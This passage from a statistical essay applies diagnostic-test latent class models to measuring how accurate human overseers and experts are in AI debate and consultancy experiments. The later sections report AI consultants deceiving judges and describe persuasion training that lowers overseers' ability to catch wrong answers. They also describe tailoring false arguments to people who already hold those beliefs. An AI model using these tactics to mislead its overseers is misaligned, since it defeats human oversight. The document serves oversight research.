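| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The two models do equally well when scored against the experts' unaided ratings, but Gemini's error is little more than half of GPT's when they are scored against the key made with Gemini's commentary. Part of this gap may be genuine, because Gemini sometimes noticed things that the experts had missed. In one video, for example, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how much of Gemini's advantage came from noticing what the experts missed and how much from its influence on the researcher.

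### Adding shared errors to the model

Analysts can extend a latent class model by adding covariance terms, which measure how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance once the truth is fixed. This approach goes back to work by Vacek (1985) and by Dendukuri and Joseph (2001). Write Se1 and Se2 for the sensitivities of the expert and the overseer, and cov for the covariance between their verdicts on true claims. In the form used by Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, the four possible outcomes for a true claim have these probabilities:

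- Both accept: Se1 × Se2 + cov
- Only the expert accepts: Se1 × (1 − Se2) − cov
- Only the overseer accepts: (1 − Se1) × Se2 − cov
- Both reject: (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) + cov

For true claims, the covariance between the expert's and overseer's verdicts can't exceed the smaller of their two sensitivities minus the product of both, because no combination of verdicts can have a negative probability. False claims have a separate covariance. More complicated patterns of dependence need further limits, and *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* notes that these limits rarely have a simple formula when there are more than two tests.

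In a debate with randomly ordered answers, each pair of raters needs only one covariance. In the running example, the covariance between the expert and the overseer is 0.025, out of a possible 0.08. Dividing 0.025 by the product of the standard deviations of the two raters' errors gives a correlation of 0.21.

This dependence is modest by medical standards. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, calculated the same measure from published studies in which the true disease status was known. For a stool examination and a blood test for the parasite Strongyloides, which work in different ways, the correlation was 0.18 among infected people and 0.17 among uninfected people. For two antibody tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs, the corresponding correlations were 0.33 and 0.49. If the correlation between the expert and the overseer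 were 0.49, the three-rater formula would give an accuracy of 99% for the expert and 87% for the overseer.

Each covariance is another unknown to estimate. The table compares the number of unknowns with the number of free frequencies when one pair of raters shares errors and when every pair does.

| Raters | Claims: free frequencies | Claims: unknowns, one pair | Claims: unknowns, every pair | Debates: free frequencies | Debates: unknowns, one pair | Debates: unknowns, every pair |
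|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 | 21 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 31 | 13 | 31 | 15 | 6 | 15 |

Three raters provide too few frequencies to estimate even one covariance between raters. Four provide enough for one dependent pair. At least five are needed to have enough frequencies for every pair to be dependent, and even then the answer may not be unique.

Schoneberg and colleagues propose a way to fit the model with only three tests. Their algorithm holds the covariances fixed while it estimates the tests' accuracies, then uses those accuracies to update the covariances, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Each step has few unknowns, but alternating between the steps adds no information to the data. The method therefore depends on good starting values, which an oversight experiment would have to get from another source.

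### Can the data show which errors are shared?

With three raters, the data can't show which pair shares errors, or even whether any pair does. Each row of the next table exactly fits the observed agreement rates in the running example (79%, 70% and 65%).

| Assumed source of shared errors | Expert | Overseer | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| Expert and overseer, covariance 0.025 | 90% | 80% | 75% |
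| Expert and overseer, covariance 0.05 | 86% | 77% | 78% |
| Expert and judge, covariance 0.025 | 88% | 88% | 70% |

Only the second row is true. The last row would lead an analyst to conclude that the overseer is as accurate as the expert.

More raters can rule out some of these explanations, but often not enough of them. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) examines models that make different assumptions about how tests share errors. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, the estimated error rates depend on which assumption the analyst chooses, yet it is "generally nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models". So a model that fits well can still give the wrong accuracies.

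Later work reached similar conclusions. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper about diagnostic studies of schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are usually very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and that few studies could realistically use more. The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes that analysts must choose the form of dependence carefully, not just allow for some dependence.

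Many researchers instead start with a model that assumes independence and check where it fits badly. If two tests agree more often than the model predicts, they add a covariance for that pair. To examine how well this works, Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four tests, of which only the first two shared errors, and only among people with the disease. They varied the sample size (500, 2,000 or 5,000 people), the prevalence, the tests' accuracy and the correlation between the two tests' errors (0.5 or 0.9). This gave 504 settings, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each.

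The best of the three checks compared the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation the model predicted. It flagged at least one pair in 74% of datasets. However, it flagged the pair that shared errors only 12% of the time, and flagged the third and fourth tests, which had independent errors, 65% of the time. The other two checks also tended to flag the wrong pair.

One of the simulated cases shows why. All four tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity, so every pair would have agreed 82% of the time if their errors had been independent. Shared errors raised agreement between the first two tests to 87%. The independence model overstated the accuracy of those two tests, which brought their predicted agreement to 86%, close to the actual figure. The distorted estimates also lowered the predicted agreement between the third and fourth tests to 79%. Their true agreement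 was still 82%, so the check flagged them instead of the first two.

An expert and an overseer who had read the same debate could mislead the check in the same way. They would probably agree more often than any other pair, and the model would fit their agreement closely but fit the other raters' judgments less well. In the simulation, the checks worked as intended in a few cases, such as when the two tests with independent errors had 90% sensitivity and specificity and the other two had 60%. An equivalent oversight experiment would need two other raters who were much more accurate than the expert.

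Across all the settings, the model that ignored the dependence typically overstated the sensitivities of the two dependent tests by about nine percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people per dataset, that share fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Shared errors are hard to find in small samples. With 500 people, the three checks detected a problem in 42% to 59% of datasets, and most oversight experiments have far fewer questions. Even if an analyst knew that the expert and the overseer should agree on 74% of questions, an observed rate of 79% on 100 questions would be only slightly more than one standard error above that.

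It is sometimes reasonable to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compared ways of identifying a genetic variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. Laboratory methods can fail for unrelated reasons, but people who read the same debate can easily be misled by the same arguments.

### Keeping the errors apart

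The simplest remedy is for experts to record their labels before they see any AI argument or overseer's verdict. Handels and colleagues tested a similar procedure with three experts and 11 patients. Each expert assessed the patients alone, using an online form that locked the answers after each stage, and the researchers withheld the biomarker results. The experts then met to discuss their disagreements. Their average agreement on the reference diagnosis rose from 52% before the meeting to 94% after, while their average confidence stayed at 85%. An analyst who had only the final diagnoses would greatly overestimate how often the experts had agreed independently.

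Experts who work without the AI may be less accurate, as the missed error about cell division suggests. But using them can still give better estimates of error rates, because their errors can be more independent. If the expert in the running example were right only 85% of the time without the debate, and the errors were independent, the three-rater formula would recover the overseer's true accuracy of 80%. With a 90% accurate expert who had read the debate, the formula estimates 83%.

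Experts sometimes have to read what the AI wrote, as when a doctor judges whether a piece of medical advice is sound. Experimenters could still remove the supporting arguments, hide that the overseers approved the advice, and ask the doctor to answer the patient's question in writing before reading the advice. They could also collect a second label after the doctor has read the arguments, to measure how often the arguments change an expert's mind. The first label should remain the reference standard. Using the second label only where the first disagreed with the overseer would repeat the mistake of discrepant analysis.

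If experts do need to read a debate, they could read a different one from the overseers. The experimenters would run the debate on each question twice and give each group one of the transcripts. A misleading quotation that appeared in only one transcript could then fool only one group. But a debater may find the same best argument for a wrong answer both times, so separate transcripts would reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

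Experimenters could measure the reduction by giving the expert and the overseer the same transcript on a random half of the questions and different transcripts on the rest. If they agreed on 79% of questions in the first half and 76% in the second, sharing a transcript would account for a covariance of 0.015, or half the difference. However, each half would need about 1,500 questions to distinguish a three-point gap clearly from chance. The comparison would also miss any errors caused by arguments that appeared in both transcripts.

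With at least four raters, it is practical to include a covariance for only the suspect pair, the expert and the overseer. Suppose the experimenters add a fourth rater who is right 70% of the time and, like the language-model judge, hasn't read the debate. The analyst can then estimate the expert's accuracy without using the expert's agreement with the overseer. As before, c is twice the agreement rate minus 1. It is 0.40 for the expert and the judge, 0.32 for the expert and the fourth rater, and 0.20 for the judge and the fourth rater. The formula gives 0.40 × 0.32 / 0.20 = 0.64. Its square root, 0.8, is twice the expert's accuracy minus 1, so the estimated accuracy is 90%.

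The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for the overseer. From these two accuracies, we would expect the expert and the overseer to agree on 74% of questions, but they actually agree on 79%. The covariance is half of this five-point difference, or 0.025.

The experimenters have to know in advance which pair to treat as dependent, which they can if they controlled who read what. The judge's and fourth rater's errors must also be independent of each other and of everyone else's, which is uncertain if the judge is a model similar to the debaters. This calculation is also less precise. With 100 questions, it gives standard errors of about nine percentage points for both the expert and the overseer, compared with about six for the three-rater formula when all errors are independent.

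With only three raters, an analyst can't estimate the covariance between the expert and the overseer but can report results for a range of plausible values. In the running example, raising the assumed covariance from 0 to 0.05 lowers the overseer's estimated accuracy from 83% to 77%. If two protocols differed by less than that, the analyst couldn't say which was better without knowing how many errors the expert and the overseer shared under each.

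## What if some questions are harder to judge than others?

Two raters who have read none of the same arguments can still make the same mistakes, because some questions are hard for everyone. Medical researchers face a version of this problem called the spectrum effect, in which a test's measured accuracy changes with the mix of easy and hard cases.

### Accuracy as an average

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many diagnostic tests that first looked promising had proved worthless. One reason was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test. It would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women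 are either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, where some are in the first weeks. Like Mulherin and Miller (2002), they prefer "spectrum effect" to the older term "spectrum bias", because the variation in performance is a real feature of tests and doesn't imply a faulty study.

Many diseases are defined by a threshold on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Tests mostly misclassify people near the threshold, so sensitivity depends on how many of the sick people are close to it:

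sensitivity = sum over groups of (share of positive cases in the group × sensitivity in the group)

In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and specificity when researchers compare hospital patients with people from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first set of figures and 50% based on the second.

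We can reasonably expect the same of overseers, though this is an inference from medicine and related experiments. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people checking greenhouse gas figures caught swapped digits far more often than misapplied reporting rules, so their overall score depended on how many errors of each kind the researchers had planted.

An overseer's accuracy on one set of questions may not apply to another. If an overseer is right on 85% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, its average accuracy is 76% when 70% of the questions are easy, but 64% when 30% are. A better AI may also make subtler mistakes, which are harder to judge, so the Hui-Walter assumption of constant error rates is doubtful.

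### How difficulty makes errors coincide

Suppose 70% of questions are easy and 30% are hard, and the three raters' errors are independent within each group. The three-rater formula still overestimates everyone's accuracy:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | True average | Three-rater estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 65% | 86% | 88% |
| Overseer | 85% | 55% | 76% | 79% |
| Language-model judge | 90% | 60% | 81% | 84% |

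The expert and the overseer are both wrong on 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%, of easy questions and 0.35 × 0.45, or 15.75%, of hard ones. Over the whole set, that is 5.3%. Two raters with the same average accuracies and independent errors would both be wrong on only 3.4%. The difference is the covariance, which for two levels of difficulty is:

covariance = share easy × share hard × expert's gap × overseer's gap

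Each rater's gap is their accuracy on easy questions minus their accuracy on hard ones. Here the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.019. It would be zero if either rater did equally well on both kinds of question.

The resulting agreement rates are 72.5% for the expert and overseer, 76.1% for the expert and judge, and 69.9% for the overseer and judge. As before, c is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the calculation for the expert is 0.450 × 0.522 / 0.398 = 0.590. The square root is 0.768, which gives an estimated accuracy of 88%. The formula fits these agreement rates exactly, so the data contain no sign of a problem.

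Using one expert and two interchangeable overseers doesn't avoid the bias, since the estimates are almost the same, at 88% and 79%. Correcting for the expert's known average error rate of 14% does worse, raising the overseer's estimated accuracy to 81%.

An error of three points would matter less if it affected every protocol equally, but it doesn't. Compare the overseer's current protocol, A, with a protocol B that helps on hard questions and slightly hurts on easy ones:

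| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy questions | 85% | 80% |
| Accuracy on hard questions | 55% | 70% |
| True average | 76% | 77% |
| Score against the expert's labels | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| Three-rater estimate | 79% | 77% |

Protocol B is better, but both methods rank it below A. The expert is right on only 65% of hard questions, so most of B's improvement there doesn't show up as agreement with the expert, while its losses on easy questions show up almost in full. This is a serious problem for oversight research because protocols are meant to help people judge questions they would otherwise find hard.

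### Separate error rates for easy and hard questions

The most direct remedy is to stratify, or estimate error rates separately for each level of difficulty. In the example, the expert and overseer agree on 81.5% of easy questions and 51.5% of hard ones. If we know that the expert is wrong on 5% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones, the one-line correction for debates recovers the overseer's accuracies of 85% and 55%. An analyst can then estimate the overseer's accuracy on another set of questions by weighting these two figures by the set's shares of easy and hard questions, provided that the questions within each group are similar to the original ones.

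Sorting the questions imperfectly still helps. In a group that is 90% easy and 10% hard, the covariance between the expert and the overseer is 0.008 instead of 0.019. But experimenters have to sort the questions before they see the verdicts. If they called a question easy because the raters agreed on it, they would count every shared mistake as an easy success. They could sort by subject, by the length of the source text or, as in Beck and colleagues' study, by the kind of error they had planted.

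If nobody knows the expert's error rates, stratifying takes far more data. On the hard questions, the three values of c are only 0.03, 0.06 and 0.02. With 30 hard questions, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, so the formula will often divide by a number with the wrong sign. Estimating the expert's accuracy on hard questions with a standard error of five percentage points would take about 8,000 such questions.

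### Random-effects latent class models

Researchers often can't sort cases by difficulty in advance. Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996), in *Random Effects Models in Latent Class Analysis for Evaluating Accuracy of Diagnostic-Tests*, proposed a latent class model that treats difficulty as an unobserved quantity. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, illustrate this with stool examinations for parasites. A heavily infected patient has more parasites to find, so the examination is more sensitive. If a second test also works better in severe cases, the two tests' errors will be correlated even when neither affects the other.

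The model gives each case a value t, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a true claim, a high t means that the claim is easy to recognise as true:

P(rater accepts the claim) = Φ(a + b × t)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The value a sets how well the rater does on a claim of middling difficulty, and b sets how much difficulty affects that rater. False claims have their own values of a and b. Every rater faces the same t on a given claim, and this produces the dependence. Once t is fixed, the raters' errors are independent. The rater's sensitivity over all true claims is:

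sensitivity = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

For example, a rater with a = 1.28 and b = 1 accepts 90% of true claims of middling difficulty, 99% of those one standard deviation easier, and 61% of those one standard deviation harder. The average across all true claims is 82%, so the rate at middling difficulty overstates the rater's overall accuracy on true claims.

Random-effects models of this kind need at least four tests. Asselineau and colleagues had five for the Campylobacter data, and both of the models with shared errors that they fitted were random-effects models. Dendukuri and Joseph had only two tests for Strongyloides, a stool examination and a blood test, and used experts' opinions of the tests as prior distributions. Among 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, the stool examination was positive for 25% and the blood test for 77%. The model that assumed independent errors estimated the stool examination's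 sensitivity at 31% (95% interval 22% to 44%), and the random-effects model estimated it at 27% (95% interval 7% to 61%). A larger sample would not remove the influence of the priors, as with any design that has too few raters.

### What happens when the model is wrong

The 2023 simulation *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* measured the effect of omitting or misplacing a random effect. Each simulated dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, and five tests. Four resembled blood tests for antibodies and could share errors, while the fifth resembled a bacterial culture and made independent errors. All five tests had a sensitivity of 65% for a typical infected person. Specificity for a typical uninfected person was 90% for the blood tests and 99% for culture.

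The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each of four patterns of dependence and fitted five models to each dataset. The table covers the datasets in which the blood tests shared errors only among infected people. It shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value, which should be about 95% of the time.

| Model's assumption | Blood tests' sensitivity | Blood tests' specificity | Culture's sensitivity | Culture's specificity |
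|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture is perfect | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All errors are independent | 80% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| Blood tests share errors among the infected | 96% | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Blood tests share errors among the uninfected | 79% | 96% | 94% | 8% |
| Blood tests share errors in both groups | 95% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

Treating culture as perfect was the worst choice, understating the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points across the four patterns. Assuming the tests' errors were independent gave nearly unbiased sensitivities but understated the specificity of culture, the one test that didn't share errors with the others. Some infected people are hard to detect and test negative on several blood tests at once. A model that assumes independence tends to classify them as uninfected, so it treats their correct positive cultures as false positives.

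In the same way, if several overseers reject the same hard but true claims, the model will tend to classify those claims as false, and an expert who correctly accepts them will look careless.

The low coverage for the blood tests' sensitivity may come partly from how the study defined the true value. It scored every model against 65%, the sensitivity for a typical infected person, but a model without a random effect estimates the average over all infected people, which was about 63%. This doesn't explain the result for culture, which had no random effect.

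The researchers recommend allowing for shared errors even when they are only suspected. When the errors were independent, adding a random effect for infected people reduced precision by at most 2%. The most general model, with random effects in both groups, gave less precise estimates for culture. It also failed fitting checks in 3% to 13% of datasets, depending on the pattern, and the researchers excluded those datasets from the results.

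They then reanalysed data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from 320 patients with fever in north-east Thailand. Each patient had a culture and four blood tests, and every model assumed that culture never gave a false positive. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, whereas the independence model predicted 49 and the most general model predicted 65. Culture's estimated sensitivity was 61% under independence, 74% with shared errors among the uninfected, and 67% with shared errors in both groups. The estimated specificity of one antibody test fell from 76% under independence to 65% in the general model.

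The general model fitted best, but there was no gold standard to show that its estimates were closest to the truth.

### A difficulty for every question

Random-effects models estimate how much difficulty varies, whereas models from crowdsourcing and educational testing estimate the difficulty of each item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. It was designed for images with two possible labels:

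P(rater is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

The log-odds of a correct answer are αβ, where α is the rater's ability and β is the item's easiness. Ability is zero for a guesser and negative for someone who reliably gives the wrong label, while easiness is always positive. An expert who is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones has log-odds of 2.94 and 0.62, so β must be 4.8 times as large for the easy questions. That ratio applies to every rater, so an overseer who is right on 85% of the easy questions must be right on 59% of the hard ones, rather than the 55% in the example above.

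GLAD uses the EM algorithm to estimate the true labels, the labellers' abilities and the images' difficulties together. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 people labelling 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model, which ignores difficulty, and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but the reported errors fit a ratio of about 1 to 25. At 25 to 1, a majority vote would make almost no mistakes.

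They also collected 3,572 labels from 20 online workers who judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and a majority vote matched them on 72%. This tests how well the model recovers labels, which is easier than measuring the workers' accuracy. The researchers note that even certified experts find the task difficult.

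*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends GLAD for language-model annotators when items vary a lot in difficulty. GLAD is less suitable for oversight. It uses one ability parameter per rater for both true and false items, so it can't describe the overseers in the COVID-19 consultancies, whose sensitivity was far higher than their specificity. Also, under GLAD a capable rater's accuracy falls no lower than 50%, or chance, even on the hardest items. A question with a convincing wrong answer can push most overseers well below 50%, and GLAD would probably treat it as an easy question with the opposite answer.

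Item response theory, the statistical theory of exams, allows for misleading questions. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, so the chance of success can fall towards zero. But exam boards know the right answers, and *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) points out that correctness is observed in the Rasch model, whereas GLAD has to infer it.

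Oversight researchers could fit a Rasch model by treating their answer key as correct. This would help them compare protocols tested on different sets of questions, as long as the sets share some overseers or questions. The model wouldn't correct the key, but it might reveal mistakes in it. If the best overseers do worse than the others on a question, the key may be wrong, or the question may mislead careful readers.

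### How many raters and questions these models need

The table gives the number of unknowns for R raters and the smallest number of raters for which the data have enough free frequencies. As in the Hui-Walter design, having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

| Model | Claims: unknowns | Claims: raters | Debates in random order: unknowns | Debates in random order: raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
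| Two known levels of difficulty | 4R + 2 | 3 | 2R | 3 |
| Random effect, same strength for all raters | 2R + 2 | 4 | R + 1 | 4 |
| Random effect, separate strength for each rater | 4R + 1 | 5 | 2R | 5 |

GLAD has one unknown for each rater and one for each question, so adding questions also adds unknowns. It needs many verdicts on each question. The two real datasets in the 2009 paper had 10 and about 22 labels per image.

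The experiments by Bowman, Khan, Rahman and their colleagues had four to six raters per question under each protocol, counting the answer key as a rater. That is enough for a random-effects model, but the other two experiments had too few raters. Khan and colleagues' data, with about 20 verdicts per question, might be enough for GLAD if an analyst pooled all four protocols, but the analyst would have to assume that the same questions were hard under each one.

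None of these experiments has enough questions to show clearly whether difficulty varies. Suppose we add a fourth rater to the example above, who is right on 80% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. A model that assumes independence can still match all six pairwise agreement rates almost exactly. The main remaining evidence of varying difficulty is how often the raters split three to one. The model predicts this split on 42% of questions, and the true figure is 39%. Distinguishing the two clearly would take about 1,000 questions, far more than these experiments used for any one protocol.

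### Margins from a panel of language models

Language models can supply many more verdicts per question than people can. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used panels of 5 to 17 language-model judges on five benchmarks with between 200 and 28,084 items. Each judge chose between two answers, A and B, and the researchers used the probability it gave to A as well as its verdict. Their model for those probabilities resembles item response theory:

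log-odds that the judge prefers A = a × q + b + effects of the judging conditions + noise

Each item has a margin q, which is strongly positive if the panel clearly favours answer A, strongly negative if it clearly favours answer B, and near zero if the panel is undecided. The parameter a measures how responsive the judge is to this margin, and b measures its general leaning towards A. The judging conditions include the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions.

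Ba and colleagues gave each item a risk score that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The score combines the uncertainty in the panel's preference, how poorly each judge's confidence matched what the other judges implied, and how much the verdicts depended on the judging conditions. On MMLU, the panel's majority vote was wrong on 23% of the test items, but on only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, the corresponding figures were 34% and 20%. The benefit was smaller and less certain on the 200-item benchmark, where the error rate fell from 21% to 16%.

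The margin measures what the panel prefers, which can differ from what is true. In one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose A although the human label was B. The risk score flagged the item only because the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. If the judges had shared a stable misconception, changing the order would not have exposed it.

Oversight researchers could use the margin to sort questions into easy and hard groups before any person judges them. This would work only if people and language models found the same questions hard, which Ba and colleagues did not test. The models that supply the margins also shouldn't serve as raters in the same analysis, because the groups would then depend on their verdicts. Even with separate models, a question that the whole panel got confidently wrong would have a large margin, so it would go in the easy group.

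## Do error rates hold still when the AI is trying to persuade?

Medical researchers can treat sensitivity and specificity as properties of a test and of the patients who take it, because nobody chooses the symptoms or the cases to make the test fail. Those rates may still change when a clinic sees harder cases. But a debater with a wrong answer to defend must try to make the overseer believe it, and further training can make the debater better at this.

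Even a perfect answer key would show only how often the overseers were right in one experiment. Their accuracy could still fall when they faced a more persuasive AI.

### Accuracy as a function of the debater

Khan and colleagues write a judge's accuracy as α(D, J), a function of both the debater D and the judge J. In consultancy, they average over sessions in which the consultant argues for the correct answer and sessions in which it argues for the wrong one. If a positive is a case where the consultant's position is true, this is:

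α(D, J) = ½ × [sensitivity(D, J) + specificity(D, J)]

An experimenter who tests several debaters and pools the verdicts estimates an average of these accuracies, weighted by the share of sessions the experimenter chose to give each debater. The average provides no information about debaters outside the experiment, including later versions of the tested debaters that have been trained further against the same overseers.

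A latent class model can get even the average error rate wrong. Suppose two interchangeable overseers judge debates in random order, and an expert answers the same questions without reading the debates. Half the debates come from a weak debater, against whom the overseers are right 90% of the time, and half from a strong one, against whom they are right 60% of the time. The expert is right 90% of the time in both halves.

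| | True value | Estimate from pooled debates | Estimate from each debater's debates separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers, weak debater | 90% | – | 90% |
| Overseers, strong debater | 60% | – | 60% |
| Overseers, average | 75% | 79% | 75% |
| Expert | 90% | 84% | 90% |

The strong debater affects the pooled model in the same way as a batch of hard questions, but its effect is easier to correct because experimenters always know which debater produced each debate.

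Separate estimates can also reveal a debater so persuasive that overseers do worse than chance. If the overseers were right only 40% of the time against the strong debater, they would agree with each other on 52% of questions, the same rate as when they are right 60% of the time. But their agreement with the expert would fall from 58% to 42%. An analyst can therefore tell the two cases apart by assuming that the expert beats chance, without assuming the same of the overseers.

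### Honest and dishonest consultants

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judges' error rates varied with the consultant. Dishonest human consultants (those assigned the wrong answer) deceived the judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right in 87% of the dishonest sessions and 74% of the honest ones. The table also includes two calculated figures. The judges' 88% accuracy with honest human consultants is calculated from their overall accuracy of 74%, assuming half the consultants were honest. The last column assumes that both error rates would stay the same with a consultant who was usually right.

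| Consultant | Sensitivity (consultant honest) | Specificity (consultant dishonest) | Accuracy, consultant right half the time | Accuracy, consultant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88% | 60% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% | 75% |

Judges look better at supervising GPT-4 than at supervising people when the consultant is right half the time, but worse when the consultant is right nine times in ten. The order changes at about two-thirds. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this, so studies of consultancy should report sensitivity and specificity separately, and latent class models fitted to consultancy data should give each overseer both parameters.

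Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly. A judge who caught it in a clumsy lie had a strong reason to reject its answer, whereas some doubt could always remain about an honest consultant. But the evidence that judges did better with a dishonest GPT-4 is weak. There were only 76 sessions, about 38 honest and 38 dishonest, so the 13-point gap between them is about one and a half standard errors. The 28-point gap for human consultants is more than three standard errors. The researchers also introduced the AI sessions late in the study, with a different mix of participants.

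The judges' mistakes give some idea of how error rates would change with more skilled debaters and consultants. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues expect this failure to become more common as consultants improve. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked evidence or used it poorly, which should become less common with skill. But they also warn that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy, in which case some of the judges' 84% accuracy in debate came from the dishonest side's mistakes. Reading the transcripts would not settle this, because a reader would have to invent the better strategy and guess whether the judge would have fallen for it.

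### What happens when the AI gets better at winning

A consultant wins when the overseer accepts its answer. With an even split between right and wrong answers, its win rate is:

win rate = ½ × [sensitivity + (1 − specificity)]

Training a consultant to win therefore pushes the overseer's sensitivity up and specificity down. A consultant who always won would leave the overseer with 100% sensitivity, 0% specificity and 50% accuracy. For the judges of human consultants in the table above, sensitivity could rise by at most 12 points, but specificity could fall by as much as 60.

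Two copies of the same debater can't both win more often, so a debate has no such built-in trend. The overseer's accuracy is the share of debates won by the debater with the right answer. Training raises this accuracy if honest arguments improve more than dishonest ones, and lowers it if they improve less.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested both cases with language-model judges. They made models more persuasive without any training, mainly by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and having a second model choose the one a judge would probably find most convincing. The second model could see neither the story nor the correct answer. As consultants became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell, because their arguments for wrong answers improved more than their arguments for right ones. In a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models, the more persuasive debaters had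 a larger advantage when defending the right answer. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. Human judges, who saw only the strongest models, were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, found a smaller benefit across nine tasks. Stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debater strength made less difference when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics or general knowledge. The encouraging trend in the earlier study may therefore depend partly on debaters being able to quote from a text the judge can't see.

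The same study also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions about a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges were about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong, so their Youden's index was near zero and their verdicts gave almost no information about which answers were right. Such a judge can still have respectable accuracy. If the consultant is right 88% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers regardless, the judge is right 80% of the time but catches only one wrong answer in ten.

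Judges were far more likely to notice that the AI's chosen answer was wrong when an opposing debater challenged it, but they were also slightly less willing to accept right answers. On the questions about a hidden text, the AI usually chose the right answer, so debate was less accurate overall than consultancy. Comparing only accuracy would therefore have favored consultancy, even though it catches fewer of the AI's errors.

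Judges also caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. The researchers hypothesize that a model tends to choose wrong answers on harder questions, whereas random assignment ignores difficulty. Specificity measured with assigned roles would then be too high for an AI that states its own view, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

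All these results come from models that developers had already fine-tuned to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending wrong answers. The 2024 study also calls its tests a proxy for training. Debate theory predicts accurate supervision only after training has converged, and prompting a model to argue doesn't test this prediction.

### Overseers who already have a view

A consultant can gain an advantage by matching its arguments to the overseer's beliefs. In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues recorded each overseer's verdict on a claim before the session started. Splitting the consultancies by that first verdict gives the following accuracies:

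| Consultant's position | Overseer already agreed | Overseer disagreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90% (135 sessions) | 75% (83 sessions) |
| False | 19% (90 sessions) | 49% (140 sessions) |

The overseers' specificity of 37% is an average of the two figures in the bottom row. An AI that argued for false claims only to people who already believed them would face overseers with a specificity of 19%. It could do this without better arguments if it could guess well what each person believes. The sessions came from only 68 people, so the percentages are less certain than the session counts suggest.

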